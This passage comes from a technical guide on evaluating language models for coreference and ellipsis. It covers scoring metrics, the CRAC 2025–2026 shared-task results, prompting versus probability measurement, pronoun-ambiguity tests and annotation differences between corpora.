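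The headword format also suits the official scorer, which counts a mention as found when its headword matches. In *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) rescored the systems, requiring the whole phrase to match. The Bourgois system dropped from 74.3 to 41.8, while a system that tagged whole phrases dropped only from 68.7 to 65.3. Anyone who needs the full phrase, for example to highlight it in a document, would pick the second system.

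### Repairing the output

Before scoring, a program has to match the model's text to the original. The shared task organisers supply a cleaning tool that first closes any mention the model left open. It then aligns the two texts by word-level edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. If the model writes "My sister knows this place", the tool matches "this" with "the" and keeps the tag.

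Bourgois and colleagues wrote their own algorithm to align the model's reply with the original text. It first matches anchors, words that occur exactly once in each text, then looks for further anchors in the gaps between them. It extends each match outwards, allows near-matches for whatever is left, and moves the tags onto the original words. Their system annotates four sentences at a time and passes up to 250 words of its earlier output to the next step, so an error could spread. Cleaning the reply after every step should prevent this, but it raised the score by only 0.01 points because badly corrupted replies were rare.

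Another option is to have the model write only the labels. Le and Ritter had Llama 2 models produce just the cluster number for each mention, and a program added the words up to the next mention. To save money, they let the OpenAI models write the whole document in one go, so any comparison between the two families also reflects this difference.

When a model works through a text in steps, it can give the same number to two different entities. Suppose entity 2 in a novel is a doctor who hasn't appeared for several pages. His mentions are no longer in the visible context, so the model may give the number 2 to a new character, and the scorer then treats the two as one person. Bourgois and colleagues renumber the entities visible at each step from 0 upwards and keep a table for converting back, which raised the score by 0.4 points. If the doctor returns, the model still can't link him to his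 earlier mentions unless one of them is in the visible context. The final system extends that context to 3,072 tokens, which covers the most recent antecedent of 99.84% of mentions.

The conversion from the corpus can fail too. In the 2026 competition, Latin scores were very low, and the organisers' baseline got 6.8. Novák and colleagues later found that the Latin corpus records coreference in two ways and that their converter had read only one. After they fixed it, the baseline scored about 37 in a preliminary run. A builder can catch many such errors by converting the gold annotation into the answer format and back, and scoring the result against the original corpus file. If the score is below 100, even a perfect answer would lose points. In the organisers' text format, for example, two omitted pronouns that depend on the same verb look the same.

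### Following instructions and understanding the text

A model may understand the passage but reply wrongly because it misunderstood the task. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of error in query rewriting. In one conversation about the Radcliffe Line, the border drawn between India and Pakistan, the user finally asks, "when was the line published". The right rewrite names the Radcliffe Line. Some models repeated the question unchanged, which Zhu and colleagues mostly attribute to a failure to use the context. Others answered "1947" instead of rewriting the question, which the researchers count as a failure to follow the instruction.

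Repeating the query and answering it made up nearly 80% of the errors. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters repeated the query 469 times and answered it 232 times, compared with 297 and 106 for the 30-billion version. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the larger model by storing its weights in 3 bits each, repeats rose to 458, while answers rose only to 125. The two errors therefore seem to have partly different causes. But a repeated query doesn't prove poor comprehension, because a model may copy the text when it hasn't grasped how much it should change.

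Worked examples show a model the form of the reply and what the annotators counted as a mention, which varies widely between coreference corpora. One French corpus in the shared task has 27.9 mentions per 100 tokens and another has 13.6, although both contain similar texts. The Gemma model trained on all the datasets together marked 28% too few mentions in the first and 64% too many in the second. Prompted models face the same difficulty, so the examples should come from the same corpus as the test items, and they should include a mention with no antecedent or a turn that leaves the dialogue state unchanged.

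Zhu and colleagues tried zero, one, five, eight and ten examples, mostly chosen at random from the training data, and reported the best result. For discourse relations the best number was eight, two per relation. For OntoNotes they could fit at most one example in the prompt, because the documents are long. Reporting the best of several settings inflates the score a little unless the builder chooses the setting on separate development items. The same applies to the wording of the instruction, which can vary widely. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark on sets of related documents, has many versions of one coreference instruction, including one that begins "Act as a data detective". Averaging over several wordings and reporting the spread is safer than picking the one that scores best.

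### Prompting or comparing probabilities

To test whether a model knows English agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or ask it in a prompt which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, using tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Probabilities generally did as well as prompts or better, and prompted answers agreed less with the probabilities as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. They concluded that failing a prompt doesn't prove a model lacks the knowledge. Their items were mostly single sentences and their models date from 2022 or earlier, so the gap between the methods may be a different size in discourse tests on current systems.

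Much of the gap between prompting and probabilities may come from models choosing answers by position. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. They asked each model to pick a sentence by letter, then swapped the two sentences and asked again. Order consistency is the share of pairs where the model picks the same sentence both times. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and always naming the same letter gives 0. Ten models scored below 0.05. One 12-billion-parameter base model had the third-highest prompted accuracy, 85%, but a consistency of 0.19. Only four models, all instruction-tuned, passed the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. For three of them, prompting and probabilities did not give significantly different results,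 and the fourth did slightly better with probabilities.

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a different result on implied meaning, such as the inference from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". Prompting usually beat probabilities, and the two measures correlated only weakly, typically at 0.10 to 0.25. Both measures are open to doubt. When the model had to choose between two sentences, Cho always listed the expected inference first, so a model that favours the first option would score very well. The probability test measured how likely "The movie is not excellent" is to come after "The movie is good", which is not quite the same as whether the second sentence implies the first.

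The probability a model gives a pronoun doesn't show whom the pronoun refers to. After "John infuriated Bill", "he" gets a single probability whether it means John or Bill. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, therefore tested four kinds of prompt. A yes/no question matched human preferences best for three of their four models, and a choice between the two names did best for the fourth. Asking the model to continue the story, as the original experiments asked people to do, worked worst. For the smallest model, the researchers discarded 92 of 1,082 continuations as ambiguous, nonsensical or plural.

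A builder can still use probabilities by replacing the pronoun with each name and comparing how probable the resulting sentences are, as researchers did with Winograd schemas. This partly measures whom the text is likely to mention next, which can differ from whom a pronoun refers to. In the human experiments that Lam and colleagues cite, people chose the first-named person 17 to 35 percentage points more often when the text already supplied a pronoun than when they were free to mention either person.

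The length of the candidates also affects the result. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so every extra token lowers the total. Suppose that "My sister knows the Lantern." has 6 tokens and a total of −18, and "My sister knows the table at seven." has 8 tokens and a total of −20. The first sentence has the higher total, but the second has the higher average, at −2.5 per token against −3. Both methods introduce some bias. In the Ukrainian tests, averaging raised accuracy from 15% to 32% on the forms of names used to address people, but lowered it from 77% to 65% on phrases modelled on Russian. *From BERT to LLMs* (2025) notes in a study of Chinese that common words also score higher than rare ones. One remedy is to score each candidate with and without the earlier lines and subtract the second score from the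 first, which leaves the change due to the context.

Builders often cannot choose between prompting a model and using its probabilities. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, uses probabilities for most models but has to prompt chat models such as GPT-5, because their probabilities are not directly accessible. Differences in score between the two groups may then reflect the format as well as the models. To avoid this, a builder can prompt every model and also use probabilities for the open ones as a check.

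### What to report about a format

1. Print the full prompt exactly as the model received it, and say how many other wordings you tried.
2. List everything in the prompt that comes from the annotators, such as gold mentions or the previous dialogue state, and say whether singletons are among the mentions.
3. Give the number, source and order of the worked examples, and name the data on which you chose them.
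4. For multiple choice, give the chance score, the order of the options and the order consistency, and say how you treat two correct options.
5. State how closely a reply must match the gold answer, and whether a headword is enough.
6. Publish the cleaning program with the share of replies it repaired and the share it could not read, and say whether unreadable replies count as wrong.
7. Report the score that the gold annotation gets after conversion into the format and back.
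8. For probabilities, report both totals and averages per token.
9. Name the exact model version and the limit on reply length, since a reply that stops early can look like a failure to find the later mentions.

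## Coreference

A coreference system can go wrong when it looks for the mentions in a text or when it groups them into clusters. This short text contains five mentions:

"Anna examined Ben. She told him to rest. The doctor then left."

The gold clusters are {Anna, she, the doctor} and {Ben, him}. A system that overlooks "him" can't link it to Ben. Another system may find all five mentions but treat "the doctor" as someone other than Anna or Ben. A question such as "Who told Ben to rest?" would reveal neither error. To assess the whole task, a test builder must compare the system's full set of clusters with the gold set and give partial credit.

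### MUC, B-cubed and CEAF

Researchers usually compute three scores, MUC, B-cubed and CEAF, and report their average as CoNLL F1, named after a 2012 competition at the CoNLL conference. Each score is an F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low. Recall is the share of the gold annotation that the system recovered, and precision is the share of the system's output that is correct.

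Suppose a system splits off "the doctor" and outputs {Anna, she}, {the doctor} and {Ben, him}.

MUC counts links. It takes *n* − 1 links to connect *n* mentions, so the gold clusters need 2 + 1 = 3. If a system splits a gold cluster into *p* pieces, it has recovered *n* − *p* of that cluster's links. Here it recovers one link for Anna and one for Ben, so recall is 2/3. Both links the system made are right, so precision is 1 and F1 is 0.80.

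For each mention, B-cubed compares the gold cluster that contains it with the system's cluster. Recall is the share of the gold cluster that is also in the system's cluster, and precision is the share of the system's cluster that is also in the gold cluster.

| Mention | Gold cluster | System's cluster | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna, she, the doctor | Anna, she | 2/3 | 1 |
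| she | Anna, she, the doctor | Anna, she | 2/3 | 1 |
| the doctor | Anna, she, the doctor | the doctor | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ben | Ben, him | Ben, him | 1 | 1 |
| him | Ben, him | Ben, him | 1 | 1 |

The averages are 0.73 for recall and 1 for precision, which gives an F1 of 0.85.

CEAF compares whole entities. It pairs each gold cluster with at most one system cluster to make the total similarity as high as possible. In the usual version, CEAF-e, the similarity of two clusters is twice the number of mentions they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. {Anna, she, the doctor} and {Anna, she} have a similarity of 4/5, and Ben's gold and system clusters have a similarity of 1, so the total is 1.8. Dividing by the two gold clusters gives a recall of 0.9, and dividing by the system's three clusters gives a precision of 0.6, so F1 is 0.72.

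The table also includes two trivial systems, one that leaves all five mentions as singletons and one that puts them all into a single cluster.

| System's output | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits off "the doctor" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Links nothing | 0 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Puts everything in one cluster | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A system that links nothing gets a MUC score of 0. But each mention still shares a cluster with itself, so B-cubed precision is 1 and recall is 0.4. CEAF pairs each gold cluster with one singleton, for a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.67. On the 0 to 100 scale that most papers use, the average is 30, although the system has resolved no coreference. The system that turns Anna and Ben into one person gets 68, and its MUC score is higher than that of the system that made a single mistake. It therefore helps to report all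 three scores, not only the average.

These figures include singletons, which many evaluations drop from both the gold annotation and the system's output before scoring. Without singletons, the system that links nothing scores 0 on every metric. The one that splits off "the doctor" rises from 0.79 to 0.83, because its extra person is removed from the output.

If singletons count, the score for linking nothing varies by corpus. In the pooled test texts of the 2026 shared task described below, Novák and colleagues count 44,756 entities and 104,882 mentions, and about 64% of the entities are singletons. A program given those gold mentions that linked none of them would score 0 on MUC, about 60 on B-cubed and about 49 on CEAF, for an average of about 36. Builders can run both trivial systems on their own data in a few minutes and publish the results next to their own system's scores.

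### OntoNotes and CorefUD

OntoNotes, for years the usual corpus for training and testing, consists mostly of short documents, often under 1,000 tokens, because annotators find it hard to track entities over long texts. The corpus also splits longer documents into parts, each annotated separately.

CorefUD is a collection of existing corpora in one file format. The public part of version 1.4 has 29 datasets in 19 languages, including novels, Bible translations, Wikipedia articles and transcribed speech. Every sentence has a syntactic analysis, from which a program can find the headword of each mention. The conversion mostly keeps the original annotation decisions, so a phrase that counts as a mention in one dataset may not count as one in another.

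Le and Ritter (2023) used OntoNotes for the early prompting experiments described in the previous section. Gan, Poesio and Yu (2024) got their best results by having models reason step by step. Novák and colleagues (2025) summarised earlier work as showing that language models struggled with the task and couldn't beat systems built for it.

### The CRAC shared tasks of 2025 and 2026

Novák and colleagues have run a competition on CorefUD every year since 2022 at CRAC, a workshop on computational models of reference and coreference. Teams get annotated training and development texts. For the test texts they get only the words and an automatic syntactic analysis, so their systems have to find the mentions, including zero mentions (omitted subjects and objects), and cluster them. A server compares their output with the organisers' private gold annotation.

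The main score is CoNLL F1 without singletons, with the headword matching described in the previous section. The organisers average scores over datasets with equal weight, so 26,000 words of Latin count as much as more than a million words of Czech news. To save computing time, they cap most test sets at 25,000 words. In 2025 they added a separate track for language models, which teams could prompt or fine-tune.

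| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 22 in 17 languages | 27 in 19 languages |
| Organisers' baseline | 56.01 | 54.54 |
| Best specialised system | 75.84 (CorPipe) | 77.11 (CorPipe) |
| Best language-model entry | 62.96 (fine-tuned Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters) | 74.32 (fine-tuned Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) |
| Best entry with prompting only | 61.74 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.19 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

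The scores from the two years are not directly comparable, because the 2026 edition added five datasets, including long Dutch and French novels. The margin over the baseline is a better guide to progress, since the organisers retrain the same baseline system on each year's data. The best specialised system beat the baseline by 35% in 2025 and 41% in 2026, and the best language-model entry beat it by 12% and 36%. The 2026 percentages are probably a little too high, because the conversion error in the Latin data, described in the previous section, lowered the baseline's score on that dataset by about 30 points and so its average by about one point.

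CorPipe, a specialised coreference system, has won every edition of the CRAC shared task since the first in 2022. *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026) describes how it processes one sentence at a time, together with as much earlier text as fits into 2,560 tokens. A pretrained encoder turns each token into a list of numbers. One layer then marks where mentions begin and end, and another links each mention to its most likely antecedent, or to itself if the entity is new. The system does not generate text, so it cannot skip a sentence or omit a bracket.

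The winning CorPipe entry, however, averages the predictions of seven models with about 42 billion parameters in total, more than the Gemma model it beat. The best single CorPipe model scored 76.18, which narrows the lead over Gemma to 1.9 points. Size also matters for specialised systems, since the smallest CorPipe model, with 269 million parameters, scored 69.19.

Programming errors caused some of the 13-point gap in 2025. The system in *Fine-Tuned Llama for Multilingual Text-to-Text Coreference Resolution* (Hejman, Pražák and Konopík, 2025) came last in the language-model track with 59.84. One of its two versions got 0 on several datasets because the file converter failed whenever a text had more than nine omitted words in a row. Both versions failed on Ancient Hebrew because the model's tokenizer splits each Hebrew word into 7.7 tokens on average, which made the documents too long. The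 version that ignored zero mentions averaged 56.5 on the development texts, and after the repairs the system averaged 71.3. Hejman and colleagues say the repaired system would have beaten every entry in its track.

The same team and Bourgois and colleagues both fine-tuned the larger Gemma in 2026 and finished within half a point of each other. Bourgois and colleagues trained the model on all datasets together, then on each one separately so that it could learn each set of annotation rules. In a trial with a one-billion-parameter model, one pass through all the data gave 54.4 on the development texts, five passes gave 60.2, and separate training per dataset gave 61.4. Most of the gain therefore came from longer training, and only about one point came from specialising.

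### Why the prompted Haiku entry scored so low

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that Anthropic released in 2025, was the only prompted model in the 2026 competition. Its prompt described the annotation rules in detail and usually included three worked examples from the same corpus, each up to 500 words long. The model scored 46.19, below the baseline.

Most of Haiku's problems began with identifying mentions. It found 54% of the gold headwords, compared with 87% for the winning CorPipe entry, and 74% of the headwords it marked were correct. Its low average is therefore a poor measure of how well it links the mentions it does find.

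The Haiku system also lost points on zero mentions. Novák and colleagues write in one place that it did not predict them, but their results show that it did in every dataset that contains them except the Catalan one. On a score for zero mentions alone, it got between 3 and 47 out of 100 on those ten datasets, while the winner got between 72 and 93.

The published scores for each dataset allow a rough estimate of how much zero mentions contribute to the gap between Haiku and CorPipe. Haiku's CoNLL F1 averages about 40 on the 11 datasets where the organisers evaluate zero mentions. On the other 16, Haiku averages about 50 and CorPipe about 77. Zero mentions explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

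The result comes from one small model with one prompt, so it doesn't show the best that prompting can do. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro got 61.74 from worked examples alone, about a point behind the best fine-tuned model that year. Its prompts could be up to 300,000 tokens long, and its score reportedly rose with the number of examples.

Gemini even beat CorPipe on Ancient Hebrew, 80.2 to 69.8. Novák and colleagues could not explain this, though they noticed that Gemini marked 2,327 mentions, close to the 2,312 in the gold annotation, while all the other systems marked fewer. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the texts come from the Hebrew Bible. Large models are trained on many translations of the Bible and may resolve references from memory. Test builders who want to measure reading rather than recall should avoid famous texts.

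### Following an entity through a long text

The 2026 competition emphasised long-range entities. An entity's range is the number of words between its first and last mention. In the French novel corpus LitBank-fr, 5% of entities with at least two mentions have a range of more than 11,583 words. In the Latin corpus, 5% of such entities have a range of more than 82 words.

An entity can have a long range without long gaps between its mentions. Hejman and colleagues measured the distance from each mention to the next mention of the same entity in the 2025 datasets. The median was 16 words, and 95% were at most 220 words. The longest was 12,398 words, for the Lanty family in Balzac's short story "Sarrasine". A system can usually track a character through a novel by linking nearby mentions, but a single missed link splits the character into two entities.

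The three scores differ widely on such a split. Suppose a novel mentions a character 100 times and the system splits the mentions halfway through the book into two clusters of 50. MUC is 0.99, because only one of 99 links is missing, while B-cubed is 0.67 and CEAF is 0.44. The average is 0.70, but a reader who asked the system for everything the character did would get only what is linked to half of the mentions.

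Novák and colleagues scored each test document separately, sorted the documents by the range of their longest entities, leaving out the top 5%, and averaged the scores over a sliding window of 50,000 tokens. CorPipe and the system by Bourgois and colleagues held up as the range increased, while the others got noticeably worse. The most useful comparison is between the two Gemma systems, from Bourgois's and Hejman's teams, because they share a model and had almost the same overall score. Hejman's system did slightly better on documents of medium range, and the two were level between 1,000 and 2,000 words. On the documents with the longest ranges, Bourgois's system had the best scores of all, while Hejman's dropped by about 15 points.

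Novák and colleagues don't say why, but the two teams handled long texts differently. Bourgois and colleagues annotated every document six sentences at a time, with up to 3,072 tokens of earlier annotated text as context. Hejman's team had the model annotate most documents in one go, but used a moving window for four datasets, three of them long literary ones. On those three, Hejman's team scored 8 to 20 points lower than Bourgois and colleagues.

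The next table compares systems on the two datasets with the longest entity ranges. It gives the 95th percentile of entity range, in words, and the CoNLL F1. The percentiles appear to include singletons, which have a range of zero, so a system that outputs too many singletons gets a lower percentile.

| | Range, French novels | Range, Dutch novels | F1, French | F1, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold annotation | 4,435 | 4,183 | | |
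| CorPipe, seven models | 1,474 | 451 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma, Bourgois and colleagues | 2,246 | 502 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| Gemma, Hejman's team | 9,370 | 476 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,575 | 5,798 | 46.7 | 39.3 |

Haiku's ranges are the closest to the gold ones, but its scores are the lowest, so a realistic distribution of ranges doesn't show that the clusters are correct. The two best systems produce much shorter entities than the annotators did. They seem to handle the main characters, since CorPipe's largest Dutch cluster has 436 mentions and the largest gold one has 479. They probably split the clusters of minor characters who disappear for a few chapters.

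Sorting documents by range only roughly isolates performance on long-range entities, because a document with a few of them also has many short-range ones, and documents differ in language and genre too. Novák and colleagues tried to design a score for long-range entities alone and gave up. With a threshold of 1,000 words, for example, the scorer would treat an entity as missing if the system's version of it spanned 990. A test builder could instead ask direct questions about characters who return after a long absence and report accuracy by length of absence.

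### Noticing that a pronoun is unclear

Cluster scores assume that every mention belongs to exactly one entity, but a pronoun sometimes fits two people equally well. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can both resolve clear pronouns and notice ambiguous ones.

They used AmbiCoref, a dataset of 962 clear and 968 ambiguous English sentences, each with two people and a pronoun. "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question" counts as clear because the person who writes an email usually has the question. "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon" is ambiguous because either woman could be moving. People had already judged some of the sentences on a five-point scale from "definitely" the first person, through "mostly ambiguous", to "definitely" the second.

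Shore and colleagues first asked models the question on its own, such as "Who wanted to ask a question?", and then tried five prompts that mentioned ambiguity or doubt. The table shows some of the results in percent. The last column is the mean of the other two, and a system that always answered "ambiguous" would score 50 there.

| | Clear sentences resolved | Ambiguous sentences noticed | Mean |
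|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3 | 3.7 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step, may answer "ambiguous" | 42.9 | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7 | 22.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o, may answer "ambiguous" | 41.9 | 83.4 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, asked to wait and check the context | 5.2 | 99.6 | 52.4 |
| o3, may answer "ambiguous" | 41.6 | 73.2 | 57.4 |

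When asked a plain question, the models resolve more of the clear sentences than people do but rarely detect ambiguity. When the prompt mentions ambiguity, GPT-4o labels nearly every sentence ambiguous, including most of the clear ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has the same problem. Shore and colleagues call this a trade-off and found no prompt that worked well for both resolving clear sentences and detecting ambiguity.

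The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people could hedge their answers. For people, "probably Matthew" counts as a correct answer to a clear sentence, and any "probably" counts as noticing the ambiguity in an unclear one. Someone who always answered "probably" and leaned towards the right person could score 100 on both. With the prompts in the table, the models could only give a name or say that the sentence was ambiguous. In another experiment, Shore and colleagues gave the models the same five options as people. GPT-4o then resolved 79.5% of the clear sentences, about as many as people did, but it chose "mostly ambiguous" only slightly more often when the sentence was ambiguous, while people's answers changed a great deal. This is better evidence that the model is insensitive to ambiguity.

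The "clear" sentences are also only fairly clear, as Shore and colleagues acknowledge. Joshua could be the one with a question, if Matthew had heard about it and wrote to offer help. When a prompt asks whether there is any doubt at all, "yes" is a defensible answer, but the scorer marks it as wrong.

The five-option test also showed a gender gap. GPT-4o gave exactly the expected answer for 52% of the clear sentences about men and 35% of those about women. The figures were 48% and 29% for Llama, and 53% and 49% for people. A test builder should include both men and women in the items and compare the scores.

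The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may balance the two skills better. The trade-off may also be specific to pronouns. Shore and colleagues also tested the models on 62 pairs of statements, where the task was to judge whether one statement follows from the other. The models rarely detected ambiguity in these pairs, even when the prompt mentioned it, so Shore and colleagues could not tell whether the trade-off exists there.

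All the AmbiCoref sentences stand alone, so the dataset doesn't test whether models use context. Adding a sentence before each one would test this. "Nora phoned Elif because she was moving house" is ambiguous alone, but "she" most likely refers to Nora after "Nora had just sold her flat" and to Elif after "Elif had just sold her flat". If a model must get all three versions right to earn a point, it will score zero if it always picks the first name or always reports an ambiguity.

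### Corpora that define coreference differently

Every score in this section depends on what the annotators of a corpus counted as coreference. In his thesis, Porada argues that this undermines many conclusions about coreference systems. He finds that researchers use several competing definitions of coreference, which raises doubts about what a benchmark measures. He also finds that different benchmarks rank the same models differently, so a result on one corpus may not hold on another.

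OntoNotes and the corpora in the CRAC competitions illustrate how far the definitions diverge:

| Corpus | Annotation decision | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | No singletons | The builder has no list of mentions that link to nothing |
| English LitBank | Only six types of entity | The scorer marks correct links between other things as errors |
| French LitBank-fr | People, places, vehicles, times and a few other types | The same |
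| English FantasyCoref | Annotators know the whole plot | A character may share a cluster with someone whose identity the story reveals only later |
| Ancient Greek and Old Church Slavonic PROIEL | Links only within 13 sentences | Returning characters count as new |
| Czech PDTSC | Conversations cut into parts of 50 sentences | The same |
| Hindi HDTB | Some parts share a cluster with their wholes | Correct separation costs points |

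These decisions may all make sense for their projects. Someone who studies characters in novels has little need to track mentions of soup bowls. But in the restaurant phone call, the customer says "We'll take it" about the last table on Saturday. A scheme like LitBank-fr's has no category for tables, so a system that correctly linked "it" to the table would lose points.

Systems rank differently on two French corpora with different annotation rules, Democrat and LitBank-fr. Most of LitBank-fr consists of excerpts from novels that are also in Democrat, but Democrat's annotators marked all referring expressions, while LitBank-fr covers only a few types. In the 2026 results, Haiku, a prompted model, scored far below the old baseline on Democrat (20.7 against 55.6) but about the same on LitBank-fr (46.7 against 46.1). Two of the top systems also changed places, by smaller margins. The Gemma system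 by Bourgois and colleagues was 1.1 points ahead of CorPipe on Democrat and 2.3 points behind on LitBank-fr. The test samples are not identical, so the annotation rules may not account for the whole difference.

Anyone choosing a coreference corpus should start from the purpose of the test and read the annotation guidelines before looking at the corpus's size. A test for a booking service needs annotation that covers objects such as tables and separates "a cheap restaurant" in general from a particular one. For a tool that indexes novels, a corpus limited to people and places may be ideal, provided that the annotators linked characters across chapters. Corpora also differ in how they treat events. Some datasets in CorefUD link "it" to the flooding in examples like "The kitchen flooded. It ruined the floor", while others ignore such cases.

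Testing on at least two corpora with different rules shows whether a ranking depends on the definition of coreference. If it does, the separate scores are more useful than their average, which depends on how many corpora of each kind the builder included. If no corpus has suitable rules, the builder can write a short guideline, have two people independently annotate a sample of the real documents, and score one person's clusters against the other's with the same three measures. Their agreement is a realistic target, since a system can hardly be expected to match one annotator better than a second annotator does.

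## Ellipsis and query rewriting

In the restaurant phone call, the clerk replies "Most people do" to "She loved the tofu stew". To understand an ellipsis like this, a reader has to notice that words are missing, find the antecedent and rebuild the meaning. Hardt points out that testing only whether a model can find the antecedent covers only part of the problem.

A test builder can ask for each step separately:

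| Step | Task | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the omission | Mark the place where words are missing. | Most people do ___. |
| Find the antecedent | Copy the earlier words that fill the gap. | loved the tofu stew |
| Rebuild the meaning | Write the reply out in full. | Most people love the tofu stew. |

The question "Do most people love the tofu stew?" requires all three steps, but a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

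### Noticing that words are missing

*The Typology of Ellipsis* (Cavar, Mompelat and Abdo, 2024) introduced the Hoosier Ellipsis Corpus, which pairs each elliptical sentence with its full form and marks the gap with underscores. Most of the examples come from linguistics publications. A later version covers 18 languages, with 375 examples for Arabic but only six for Croatian.

In *Computing Ellipsis Constructions*, Cavar, Tiganj and colleagues (2024) used the corpus for three tasks: deciding whether a sentence contains an ellipsis, marking where the missing words belong, and writing the sentence out in full. They fine-tuned BERT on the first two. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on ten features of each sentence, such as how many verbs it has and how often "too" appears. They then ran the same tests on GPT-4 Turbo, with and without four worked examples.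 The table shows accuracy on English.

| Task | Trained classifiers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an ellipsis? | 94% (BERT), 74% (logistic regression) | 72% | 59% | 64% |
| Where is it? | 70% (BERT) | 15% | 18% | 26% |
| What is the full sentence? | – | 25% | 22% | 34% |

The prompts in the GPT-4 Turbo tests probably account for part of its low scores. They explained ellipsis as gapping, pseudogapping ("Anna will drink the tea, and Ben will the coffee"), stripping ("Anna drank the tea, and Ben too") and sluicing, but left out verb phrase ellipsis, although the English test sentences include many cases of it. A model that followed the prompt literally would wrongly decide that "Anna drank the tea, and Ben did too" contains no ellipsis. The detection prompt in the first study had no such list, and GPT-4 scored higher with it in both English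 (72% against 59%) and Arabic (87% against 61%). The model version also changed, so the list may not explain the whole difference. BERT didn't have this problem because it learned from the corpus labels what the annotators counted as ellipsis.

BERT's 94% may be somewhat too high. About half of the English ellipsis examples come from a dataset in which sentences come in groups of five that are identical except for one or two nouns. Cavar and colleagues shuffled the sentences at random and don't mention keeping the groups together, so BERT may have trained on near-copies of its test items.

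In the gap-marking task, a model's sentence had to match the gold one exactly, so "Most people ___" would score the same as no answer. GPT-4 Turbo's score for writing out Arabic sentences rose from 1% to 35% when it saw four examples. Four examples can hardly teach a model how Arabic ellipsis works, so the 1% probably reflects the form of its replies. Someone testing only whether a model notices omissions should define ellipsis with examples of every type in the test and accept any reasonable position for the gap.

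### Finding the antecedent

Aralikatte, Lamm and colleagues (2021), in *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering*, treated finding the antecedent as a reading comprehension task. The system reads the whole document, takes the sentence with the ellipsis as the question, and answers with the stretch of text that fills the gap. In one of their examples, the question is "I don't know how, but it did", and the answer is the preceding sentence, "The whole thing worked out." This format let them use systems built for question answering and supplement the scarce annotated ellipsis data with other reading comprehension data. They had only 264 training examples of verb phrase ellipsis, all from the *Wall Street Journal*, and 1,400 of sluicing, from the *New York Times*.

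Each answer's score was its word overlap with the gold antecedent. In one item, the gold antecedent was "shot upward" and a model chose "it shot upward". Two of its three words are right and none is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The best system, a BERT model trained on several tasks together, averaged 86.0 on sluicing and 78.7 on verb phrase ellipsis, compared with 70.0 and 72.9 for the best earlier systems. The test set for verb phrase ellipsis had only 78 items, so the improvement of almost 6 points amounts to about five items.

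The format covers only antecedents that are a single continuous stretch of the text. Aralikatte and colleagues followed earlier work in ignoring sluices whose antecedent the annotators had paraphrased. Their system did badly when the antecedent came after the gap, as in "I don't know why, but they seem to need a story." It didn't have to find the gap, because it was given the sentence containing it. It also didn't have to change the antecedent's form to fit the gap, for example from "loved" to "love".

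Other corpora would support similar tests. According to the review by Cavar and colleagues, the Santa Cruz sluicing corpus has 4,700 examples in which annotators marked the antecedent and the omitted content. NoEl, a corpus of noun ellipsis such as "I'll take two", has 946 cases from the scripts of 100 films. That is only about 14 per 10,000 tokens, so anyone collecting examples from ordinary text needs to read a great deal of it or search for likely patterns and check the results by hand.

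### Rebuilding the event

People can often guess a missing verb from the words around the gap. In "The butcher sliced the ham, and the baker the bread", a reader could fill in "sliced" without looking at the first half. ELLie, the dataset introduced in *We Understand Elliptical Sentences, and Language Models Should Too* (Testa, Chersoni and Lenci, 2023), varies how much such guessing helps. It has 575 English sentences in groups of five. In three sentences of one group, a journalist writes an article and a professor "a book", "a magazine" or "an apple", in order of decreasing plausibility. The other two change what the journalist writes. The missing verb is always "writes".

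Testa and colleagues tested whether BERT and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could supply the missing verb. BERT filled a blank in front of the object, as in "What the reporter did was ___ the camera." It found the verb in 60% of the sentences where both events were typical and in 43% of those with an impossible event, such as writing an apple. GPT-2 continued the text without seeing the object and found the verb in 24% and 19% respectively, even with three attempts.

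The impossible sentences are the most useful part of the design because general knowledge suggests the wrong verb. A model that fills the gap with a plausible verb will answer that the professor eats the apple, but the correct verb, "writes", can only come from the first clause. BERT's lower score on these sentences suggests that it partly relied on plausible guesses in the other sentences.

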